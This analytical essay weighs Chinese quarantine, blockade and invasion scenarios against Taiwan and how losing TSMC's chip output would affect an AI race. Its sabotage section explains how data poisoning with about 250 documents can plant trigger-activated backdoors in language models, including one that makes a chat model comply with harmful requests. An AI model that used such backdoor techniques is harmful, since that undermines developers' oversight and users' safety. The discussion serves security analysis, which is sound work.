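If China's leaders came to fear American AI, Taiwan would be the nearest place where they could act on that fear. They could cut the island off without landing troops, and this may be more likely than an invasion, though forecasters often ask only about invasion.

### Quarantine, blockade, missiles and invasion

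In a quarantine, China's coast guard and maritime militia would stop merchant ships bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement. In a blockade, China's navy would close Taiwan's ports by force. A missile campaign would hit ships, ports, air bases or power stations, and an invasion would put tens of thousands of troops ashore.

The difference between a quarantine and a blockade is mostly legal. Only a blockade is an act of war, explains Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, in *Report Launch* (2025), a transcript from the Washington research institute CSIS. Because Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, it could describe even quite military actions as a domestic matter and cite a breach of Chinese law on making or exporting chips as the reason. Swift considers a quarantine the least dangerous option and a full military campaign, such as a landing, the most dangerous.

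| Option | What China would do | Likely warning | How it could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Board merchant ships and turn some back | Days or less, because the ships already patrol nearby | Taiwan's navy escorts ships and someone opens fire |
| Blockade | Stop traffic with submarines, mines, warships and aircraft | Days, since a large exercise could turn into one | The United States escorts convoys and the fighting reaches its bases |
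| Missile campaign | Bombard ships, ports, bases or the power grid | Hours or days, because the launchers are already in range | Taiwan assumes that a landing will follow and fires back at the mainland |
| Invasion | Bombard the island, then land troops by sea and air | Weeks, because troops and ferries have to gather on the coast | Both sides attack bases in Japan and Guam, and perhaps the Chinese mainland |

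The warning times are rough estimates based on the preparations each operation would need. The options also overlap. The Irish Times' *War games around Taiwan* (2026) describes a "blockade by fire", which could cut off Taiwan's supplies with less disruption to other countries. War on the Rocks' *A Chinese Economic Blockade of Taiwan Would Fail or Launch a War* notes that Beijing could declare a zone closed and threaten to attack any ship inside it, as Russia did off Ukraine in 2022. Shipping companies might then stay away before China fired a shot.

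### What the intelligence agencies think

In their March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification (Liang, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). The agencies also think Chinese officials know that a landing would be extremely difficult and could easily fail. The director of national intelligence told senators that China was still building the ability to take Taiwan by force (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

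This can be true even though American officials have warned about 2027 for years, because governments prepare for many wars they don't intend to start. In February 2023 the CIA director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had ordered his military to be ready to invade by that year, and many people took this as a date for the war. The Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026).

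The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists called the new judgment faulty. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complain that the agencies hedged on the most likely kind of Taiwan crisis. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese research institute, objects that the public analysis covers only an invasion. The foundation's objection is important because China could impose a quarantine in 2027 even if the agencies are right about that year.

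### The case for pressure short of war

In the last days of 2025, China held a high-intensity exercise called Justice Mission 2025 in the waters off Taiwan. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported that the exercise was meant to assert Beijing's claim to the island.

Hsu (2026) argues in *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China’s Gray-Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* that such exercises show what China is most likely to do. Hsu, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, wrote the study while visiting Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. He expects gray-zone tactics (coercion short of open war), specifically a quarantine or blockade and the sabotage of the undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

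Hsu observes that China's recent large exercises focused more on surrounding the island and cutting off its ports than on landings. He adds that Taiwan is better prepared for an invasion than for a blockade. It has bought weapons to fight off a landing and raised defense spending to 3.32% of GDP, but it imports most of its energy and can't escort enough merchant ships. His third reason is that Xi has purged so many senior officers that China's military will need time before it can manage something as complex as an invasion.

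The purges are probably Hsu's best evidence, because they affect a landing much more than a coast guard operation. The exercises are weaker evidence, since China intends them partly as a message and may rehearse whatever frightens Taiwan with the least effort. Hsu also counts a blockade as a gray-zone tactic, although it is legally an act of war. A quarantine could well be more likely than an invasion even if a blockade is not.

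Analysts disagree about whether a blockade would work. An Atlantic Council publication describes it as Beijing's most viable option, while the War on the Rocks article concludes that it would fail or start a war.

### News from the autumn of 2026

Taiwan's politics have moved in a direction Beijing dislikes. In local elections on November 28, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes unification, won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022, though it did not win Taipei. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the result makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections.

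In late November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said that Beijing might take major action if it disliked the result of the presidential election. He said people were now talking about 2028, according to *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione*, a report in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale.

The same report gives Taiwanese counts of Chinese navy, coast guard and other government vessels between Japan and the South China Sea: 53 on October 28, more than 100 on November 3 and 55 on November 12. The fall by half in nine days looks more like the end of an exercise than preparation for an attack. By December 4, Taiwan's daily count was down to 11 aircraft and eight ships. China also spent weeks that autumn practicing landings on a beach facing Taiwan, according to Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*,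 a Romanian report based on *The Telegraph*. This evidence is newer than Hsu's study and weighs slightly against his view that landings are a secondary part of Chinese training.

### What forecasters say

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds come from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which appeared before mid-2026, so they don't reflect the autumn's news. Its author thought 22% was perhaps a bit high and bet accordingly, but noted that other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict.

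If there has been no invasion by the end of 2027, Manifold's odds imply a chance of about 19% over the next two years, or 10% a year. That is much more pessimistic than the agencies' statement sounds, but the agencies described what China's leaders plan, and a war could begin with a crisis that nobody planned. Manifold's traders also bet play money, so they lose little by being wrong. Their odds are a rough indication that informed amateurs don't think an invasion is a remote possibility.

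### The invasion wargames

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a war game they ran 24 times for CSIS to simulate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They based some rules on weapons data and others on history. For example, they used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how quickly China could bring troops ashore. They played a base scenario with the most likely assumptions three times, then varied the assumptions.

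Every game began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. In the base scenario, Taiwanese troops still contained the landing while American submarines, bombers and fighters, often with Japanese help, crippled the Chinese fleet. Taiwan stayed autonomous in most games. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and in three weeks it suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

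Cancian and colleagues found that the defense worked only if Taiwan's army held the line and American forces joined the fighting quickly, used their bases in Japan and had enough long-range missiles to hit the Chinese fleet from a safe distance. If Taiwan surrendered before help arrived, the other conditions made no difference. China could also gamble that an American president wouldn't accept such losses, so a war it would probably lose might still look worth starting.

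### The blockade wargames

In *Lights Out?* (2025), the same three researchers ran 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They defined four levels of Chinese escalation: boarding ships, using submarines and mines, openly attacking ships, and a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four levels, from defending only the waters near Taiwan to striking the Chinese mainland. The researchers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games and let the players escalate as they liked in the other five. Each turn represented a week.

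Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. If no new supplies got through, natural gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Electricity production fell to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Taiwan could defeat a blockade that relied only on boarding ships. Without US help, it lost 40% of inbound ships when China used submarines and mines, even when Taiwan fought as hard as it could.

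American convoys usually kept the island supplied, but with heavy losses. In one game, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered by the twentieth week. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

In two of the five free games, players escalated until American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Japan and Guam. Five games are far too few to estimate a probability, and the rules excluded nuclear weapons, so the games can't show how a general war would end. But even players who were reluctant to escalate answered each small step with another.

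Cancian and colleagues also concluded that a blockade is a poor way to begin an invasion. It alerts other countries, and China can lose ships and aircraft it would need for the landing. A failed blockade is therefore more likely to grow into a naval war with the United States than into a landing on Taiwan.

The games may make a quarantine look too easy to defeat. Taiwan could beat one with military force, but Hsu notes that sending the navy against ships that China says are enforcing the law could make Taiwan look like the aggressor. Jennifer Kavanagh of the research institute Defense Priorities, speaking at the CSIS launch, doubted that many countries would join a coalition just because their ships had to sail a little farther out. These political difficulties may be why a quarantine would appeal to Beijing.

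### Would AI give Beijing a reason to act?

China could attack Taiwan to deny the United States chips. It wouldn't have to bomb TSMC's factories, because they need constant electricity and the CSIS games suggest that a blockade could cause severe power shortages within weeks.

A quarantine might let China be more selective. In the CSIS games, ships bound for Taiwan had to stop at Chinese ports for inspection, so in principle Beijing could let food and fuel through and claim control over chips. But chips usually leave by air, so China would have to stop aircraft too, which would be harder to pass off as a customs check.

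Beijing could also use the pressure to bargain. The forum post on Taiwan war timelines suggests that it might demand looser American export controls, or access to the technology of TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. American leaders who didn't take AGI seriously might see these as small concessions for ending a crisis. Bargaining is the most plausible AI-related motive, because China would gain chips instead of only destroying its rival's supply, and it wouldn't need to win a war.

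China's leaders might also want to attack before American AI makes success impossible, for example by giving Taiwan's defenders huge numbers of cheap autonomous drones. But attacking early only makes sense if China has a good chance of winning now. In the earlier example of preventive war, a trailing state with a 40% chance of winning might attack before its chance fell to 5%. If its chance today were only 10%, it would do better to wait, however little damage war would do, provided its rival offered it a share of the benefit in the meantime. The invasion games suggest that China's chance is poor, and the purges give it a reason to wait until its new commanders have some experience.

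AI might also make Beijing more confident. In September 2026, a Chinese company, BladeAI, published a simulation in which China disables much of Taiwan's defenses within 48 hours. Antena 3 reports that the company had been offering a Chinese military academy a module that identifies targets. The simulation is partly marketing. Even if China could do this, an invasion could still fail, since in the CSIS games China also destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force at the start and still usually lost.

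### Do the chips protect Taiwan?

People who believe in a "silicon shield" argue that Taiwan's chips deter China from attacking. An attack would damage every large economy, including China's, and China would lose a source of its own AI chips. The chips also give the United States more reason to fight.

Capturing the factories wouldn't solve this problem. One side or the other would probably destroy them during an invasion. Even if the factories survived, they would need imported machines and the cooperation of TSMC's engineers. China could therefore hope to deny the chips to others, but it couldn't count on having them itself.

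AI makes Taiwan's chips more valuable, which strengthens its "silicon shield" but also makes the island a more tempting target. American export controls probably weaken the shield, because the fewer chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses by attacking. New American factories could also weaken it by giving Washington less reason to defend the island. Neither change is likely to go far before 2028, because chip factories take a long time to build.

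### Why AI may matter little to the decision

Specialists give mostly political reasons for a possible attack. American intelligence agencies expect China's leaders to consider how ready their military is, what happens in Taiwanese politics and whether the United States would intervene. The CSIS researchers imagined Xi acting on a long-held plan, because of pressure at home or in response to a provocation by Taiwan. Chen, the deputy foreign minister, worries about an election. AI is not among these reasons. That may partly be because specialists on Taiwan underestimate AI, just as AI researchers may overestimate it.

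China's leaders also may not think that AGI will decide the contest. The US director of national intelligence told senators that China aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, which suggests that it expects the competition to continue past 2027. But that target comes from a Chinese plan published in 2017, so it is weak evidence of how Xi sees AI now. He could change his mind quickly if AI gave the United States an obvious military advantage.

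An attack to cut off the supply of chips makes most sense to a leader who is convinced that AGI will be decisive and will arrive in roughly two to five years. If Beijing thought AGI was a few months away, cutting off new chips would come too late, as it would in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and if it thought AGI was decades away, it would have no reason to hurry.

### War before AGI

The forum post gives reasons unrelated to AI why war might come before AGI. Xi was 72 when the post appeared and might want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Slower growth and an aging population may also convince Beijing that its position will get worse.

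The strength of this argument depends on when AGI arrives. At Manifold's implied rate of 10% a year, the chance that an invasion comes first is about 10% if AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and 61% if it arrives at the end of 2035. At 3% a year, which may be closer to what the intelligence agencies' judgment suggests, the chances are 3% and 24%. People who expect AGI later therefore have more reason to worry about a war unrelated to it.

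The author concedes that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give his argument less weight, and the AI Futures Project's latest dates make that concession more important. But he objects that the group's forecasts don't mention the possibility of war. A war over Taiwan would probably delay AGI, so forecasts that leave it out will tend to be too early, by an amount that depends on how likely the war is and how long the delay would be.

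## What would losing Taiwan's chip factories do to an AI race?

A war over Taiwan could cut off most new AI chips, but the chips already in data centers would keep running. The length of any delay to AGI would depend on how fast the number of installed chips would otherwise have grown and on how much developers could do with the chips they had.

The world's stock of AI computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and growth has been a little slower since. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the stock grows at the same rate, about 60% of it is less than a year old at any time, so developers would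 soon notice if new chips stopped coming.

Old chips stay useful for longer than this growth suggests. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers dropped those chips because better ones were available, so after a supply cutoff they would have a reason to keep the old ones running.

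### How much of the supply depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips and nearly all of its newest generation in Taiwan, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on it for their AI chips.

The main alternative is TSMC's site in Arizona, where the company broke ground in 2021 and began commercial production in late 2024. In 2026, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counted one working factory out of six planned. TSMC has since raised its planned investment to more than $265 billion, but part of the output goes into Apple products and AMD's general-purpose server processors. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in the United States, and he wants to raise that share to 40% and then 50%.

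Moving advanced chip production to the United States will take a long time. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be there by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). The American chip industry's trade association gives a more hopeful forecast of almost 30% of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometers by 2032, according to Taipei Times (2025), but that category includes chip generations that are several years old.

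Even AI chips made in Arizona currently depend on Taiwan, because they need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia. It plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona, but until they open, a blockade would leave American-made AI processors that need TSMC's packaging unfinished.

Packaging would probably be the tightest limit after a cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced processor output. Factories outside Taiwan that now make phone and laptop processors could therefore, in principle, make many AI processors instead, although engineers would have to adapt designs written for TSMC. There is no similar reserve of packaging capacity, though Intel, TSMC's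 main packaging rival, could take some of the work. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so its supply might survive if the war didn't spread to South Korea.

TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than three years to reach commercial production, in peacetime and with the company's engineers available. A government at war might spend more and speed up permits, but those engineers might be trapped in Taiwan. Published guesses range from 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC to about 15 years of sharply reduced world output. The 15-year guess dates from 2022, before the Arizona factory began commercial production.

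In October 2026 Anthropic told American regulators, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan was at an early stage and might not reduce its risk much "within the foreseeable future". The filing, quoted in the Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*, specifically mentions a blockade. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, though Anthropic's policy paper *2028* left this one out.

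### What a cutoff does to the stock

Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute, and its stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year. It expects to have 2.5 units after one year and 6.25 after two, so it plans to add 1.5 units in the first year and 3.75 in the second. A war then cuts off the 80% of new chips that would have come from Taiwan. The country adds only 0.3 units in the first year and 0.75 in the second. It ends the first year with 1.3 units, or 52% of what it expected, and the second with 2.05 units, or 33%.

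More generally, if a share s of the new supply survives and the stock normally grows g-fold a year, then after t years the country has this fraction of the compute it expected:

s + (1 − s) / g^t

| Time since the cutoff | 20% of new supply survives | 5% of new supply survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 81% |
| 6 months | 71% | 65% |
| 1 year | 52% | 43% |
| 2 years | 33% | 20% |
| 3 years | 25% | 11% |

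The right-hand column is more realistic for American companies, given TSMC's share and the packaging problem, at least until the Arizona packaging plants open. Both columns assume nobody builds replacement factories, which is reasonable for the first two years but increasingly pessimistic after that.

A temporary blockade would do much less harm than a lasting loss of the factories. If no new chips arrived for six months and production then resumed at the level it would have reached anyway, the United States would have 77% of its expected compute at the end of the first year and 91% at the end of the second. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI for years would have to destroy the factories or keep them closed.

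The leading company could also take compute from others, since the top AI developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans a seizure that would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, as much as it grows in a normal year. If 5% of new supply survived a cutoff, OpenBrain would then have slightly more compute after one year than it had expected without the war or the seizure, but only about half as much as expected after two years. Its rivals would lose their projects, and the public would lose whatever services the seized chips had provided.

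### Early and late in the race

The AI Futures Project credits algorithms with about half of AI progress. If they kept improving at the old pace after a cutoff and 20% of new chip supply survived, a level of AI that had been one year away would take about 1.5 years, and one that had been three years away would take about 3.8 years. If 5% survived, the figures would be 1.8 and 4.5 years. The true delays could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and an economic crisis would leave AI companies with less money. New factories would shorten the longer delays.

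These delays are long enough to matter to forecasts of AGI, though shorter than some people might expect from the loss of nearly all new AI chips.

The effect is much smaller once AI does the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches a 25-fold speedup in algorithmic progress by August 2027. If algorithms and compute contributed equally before the speedup, growth in compute would then account for only 1/26 of progress, or about 4%, so losing that growth would hardly slow OpenBrain. China would lose its supply of foreign chips at the same moment and would have a much smaller stock, so the cutoff would preserve the American advantage.

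This depends on the disputed assumption that a software-driven intelligence explosion can run on a roughly fixed number of chips. The AIs doing the research need chips, and so do their experiments. If experiments turned out to be the bottleneck, thousands of brilliant AI researchers would spend their time waiting for computers, and the 25-fold speedup would not happen without more hardware. In that case a cutoff would slow the race at any stage. Someone who thinks Taiwan's factories would still decide the race in its last few months must therefore doubt the kind of explosion *AI 2027* describes.

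### Which side loses more

American developers would lose far more chips than Chinese ones because they buy far more. Huawei, which makes its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute by rated speed, according to Epoch AI, though real performance may be lower. Huawei took the lead because official Nvidia exports to China paused after Washington tightened its controls. The pause also made China's supply less dependent on Taiwan.

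Losing the factories would narrow the American lead over China in AI compute, but only slowly. Epoch AI's estimates put roughly 72% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 10% in China. If the current stock is 100 units, normal growth would add 150 in the next year. About 100 of those would be Nvidia designs, and Huawei would make about 4 if its output were 4% of Nvidia's. If a war stopped all production except Huawei's, after a year the United States would still have 72 units and China would have 14, so the American advantage would fall from about 7 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

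In the second year Nvidia would normally have made about 250 units. If Huawei made 1% as much, which is roughly what Epoch AI expects by 2028 without foreign memory chips, China would reach 16.5 units and the ratio would be 4.4 to 1. This estimate is pessimistic for the United States because it assumes that Intel, Samsung and the Arizona factories produce nothing for American AI. If American developers kept even 5% of their expected new supply, the ratio would settle at about 5.5 to 1.

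China would also stop receiving smuggled chips, because the smugglers deal in the same Taiwanese products. It would keep the ones it already had.

### A calculation that favored China

In 2025 a forum writer tried to calculate how an invasion would change *AI 2027*. The calculation starts in May 2025, when OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold. China invades Taiwan in March or November 2026, and new American supply falls to as little as one-eighteenth of its former level. The US government responds by merging the country's AI companies, and China steals Agent-2 in early 2027.

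The author ran two versions. In the first, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the chips makes research twice as fast. An invasion in November 2026 leaves OpenBrain eight months ahead, and one in March leaves it three months ahead. In the second, research speed is proportional to compute, and after a November invasion both companies reach the same goal at the same time, in late 2028. The author concluded that the war would probably rule out the "slowdown" ending.

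Neither invasion happened, but the reasoning would apply to a later one. Its estimate of the American loss is reasonable on current figures. The main problem is that the simulation keeps DeepCent's compute growing fivefold a year, as though Taiwan were still supplying it, even though the author says both countries would have to rely on domestic chips. With those numbers, DeepCent matches OpenBrain's compute about 13 months after a November invasion.

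Huawei can't grow nearly that fast. If its output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028, while Nvidia's grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's output grows only about 25% a year. If China's compute grew 40% in the year after the invasion, as in the example above, DeepCent would end that year with only about a quarter of OpenBrain's compute, so most of the American hardware advantage would survive.

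The worry about the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* may still be justified. In that ending, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as China but loses its lead anyway, because DeepCent has a stolen model and OpenBrain switches to a safer but slower AI. A four-to-one advantage would leave even less room for that caution. So the theft matters more to this result than the loss of the chip factories.

### The cost outside AI

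The economic damage would reach far beyond AI companies. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, it could begin before any fighting and would be hard to reverse. The firm says any estimate of the total cost is uncertain because a conflict could take many forms, important data on the chip supply chain isn't public, and trade models often leave out things like the movement of people and ideas.

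The pandemic chip shortage gives a rough sense of scale. Goldman Sachs estimated that a shortage of about 20% affected 169 industries and would take 0.5 to 1% off GDP growth. Taiwan makes nearly two-thirds of the world's chips, according to DW, so losing its factories would take off roughly 1.6 to 3.3% if the damage grew in proportion to the shortage. That is probably much too low, because manufacturers can get through a 20% shortage with stockpiles, substitutes and delayed orders, but many would have to stop production if most chips disappeared. The calculation also leaves out sanctions, lost shipping and the war itself.

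Losing Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China's economy more than America's. Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in semiconductor supply as the United States. China could therefore deprive America of more AI chips than it lost itself and still suffer the deeper recession.

RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a tabletop exercise about China attempting to unify with Taiwan. The participants, who included officials from the US executive branch and Congress and people from chip-dependent industries, found that there was generally no good short-term response to the loss of chips. RAND argues that the countries best able to withstand such a loss have the advantage, and that this could be a strong deterrent if those countries are the United States and its allies.

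## Could a cyberattack stop a rival's training run?

A cyberattack could plausibly set a rival back by weeks, and perhaps a few months, but it probably couldn't stop a determined project for good. It could waste the work of the rival's chips while leaving every chip in place, whereas losing Taiwan's factories would leave a developer short of new chips for years.

### What an attacker could interfere with

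*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, lists several kinds of sabotage. An attacker could poison the training data, or corrupt the weights or the gradients (the small corrections to the weights at each step). An attacker could also target the software that deals with faulty chips, or the power and cooling. Hackers could do much of this from outside, and spies or blackmailed employees could do it from inside.

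| Target | Main effect on the project | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Makes the finished model untrustworthy | Screening, and further training on clean data |
| Weights or gradients | Slows the project or makes its results untrustworthy | Saved copies of the weights, and comparison with earlier runs |
| Fault-handling software | Slows it, because chips sit idle | Engineers who notice the lost time |
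| Power or cooling | Stops it until someone makes repairs | Backup power, spare parts and other sites |

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is partly random, so a disappointing model needn't look like the result of an attack. But the need to stay hidden also limits the damage a saboteur can do. Researchers track a model's error rate throughout training and compare it with what smaller runs led them to expect, so they would probably notice corruption bad enough to ruin the model.

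Insiders have interfered with training before. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, said in 2024 that it had fired an intern for maliciously disrupting model training, though it disputed reports of heavy losses.

### Why a crash costs less than a hidden fault

Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and resume from the latest one if a run crashes. Large runs crash often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. The run still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

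An attack that only crashes a run therefore delays it by the few hours of training lost, plus the time it takes to repair the machines and shut the attacker out. Interfering with the fault-handling software could cause a longer delay. If the share of useful time fell from 90% to 75%, a run that should take 90 days would take 108.

Hidden corruption is worse because every checkpoint saved after it began contains it. Suppose a saboteur corrupts a run on day 30, the developers notice on day 60, and they need two weeks to find the cause. They can go back to the checkpoint from day 30, so they lose 44 days. If they can't tell when the corruption began, they have to start over and lose all 74 days. The project as a whole loses less, because the company's other chips and researchers can keep working.

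### What the poisoning experiments found

Much training data comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to affect a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

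Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size tested, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In the chat model test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

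The results may not hold for the leading models, which are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complicated behaviors, which might need more poison. In the English-to-German test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the hidden behaviors survive realistic versions of the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant.

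In a race to AGI, the bigger limit of this kind of poisoning is that it leaves the model's ordinary abilities intact. A model that writes gibberish after a secret phrase can still be finished on time and do everything else its developers wanted. The experiments don't show that a few hundred documents could make a model worse at everything, which would probably take many more. The delay would come after developers found one trigger, because they couldn't easily prove there were no others. If they meant to use the model for AI research or military planning, they might retrain it on data they trusted more.

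### Security levels and where the laboratories stand

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a five-level security scale that rates developers by the strongest attacker they could reliably hold off.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | A professional hacker or capable group looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
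| 3 | Leading criminal groups, or insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state, with about 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion | Years |

RAND designed the scale around the theft of weights rather than sabotage. Weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the building. Those limits don't keep out harmful data, and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would come to only a couple of megabytes of text.

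*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top security level, is meant to cover sabotage as well as theft. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world, containing enclaves where only approved code can access the model weights. New data must stay in a separate area while software and people check it for poisoning.

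Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current checks aren't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They also find gaps in current AI chips. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to help protect their memory, and commercial security designs don't cover physical tampering.

Isolation can also slow a project down. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites, as OpenBrain does with its linked campuses in *AI 2027*. An American company like OpenBrain might have to work more slowly to reach the top level, so fear of sabotage could delay it even if nobody attacked.

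Outsiders can't place each laboratory on the scale with confidence, but nothing public suggests that any had reached level 5 in 2026. Thiergart's group hopes to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was more optimistic. He put OpenBrain at level 2 at the end of 2025, level 3 at the end of 2026 and level 5 by the end of 2027. He put DeepCent at level 1 at the end of 2025 but expected it to reach level 5 slightly sooner than OpenBrain.

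Many specialists doubted that security could improve this quickly. At a November 2024 workshop that Dean used as a source for some of his estimates, 27 people considered a government that made AI security its top defense priority and spent over $100 billion on it. Fifteen doubted that it could bring a whole AI project to level 5 in under six months. Thiergart's six-month timeline is easier to believe because developers would have done the slow work years earlier, such as construction and changes to chip designs.

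AI companies are unlikely to achieve adequate security against other states on their own. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, a conflict of interest they disclose. But RAND, which doesn't sell such products, concluded in 2024 that good enough security would take far more investment than developers seemed likely to make.

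Methods are even harder to keep secret, and a saboteur who knows how a project works can choose a better target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such methods and notes that some ideas can leak in a brief conversation.

### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, is the best-known case of sabotage through software. It reached machines that had no internet connection and damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant.

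Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The plant had about 9,000, according to Dawn's report on their follow-up study. Losing one machine in nine for a year would set production back about six weeks. Iran also shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, according to the follow-up's text in Iran Times (*Stuxnet hit ‘significant’*), so the full delay was probably longer.

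The attackers seem to have limited the damage to avoid discovery. An earlier version of the worm closed valves in 6 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). That could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The worm also took over the monitoring system, so the operators had no warning.

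Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, which quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. Those totals cover five years, so they could hide a slowdown in one of them. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the attack may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) explains that it exposed weaknesses Iran could then fix. Intelligence agencies, however, have maintained that the worm slowed production.

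A training run should be easier to restore than a hall of broken centrifuges, because developers can keep copies of the weights. Damaged AI chips would be a closer parallel. According to CBS News, Albright thought Iran had limited supplies of the special metals for centrifuges, so each centrifuge it lost was harder to replace. An attack that wore out AI chips would do the most damage if a war had already cut off the supply from Taiwan.

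### Do stronger AI hackers help the attacker or the defender?

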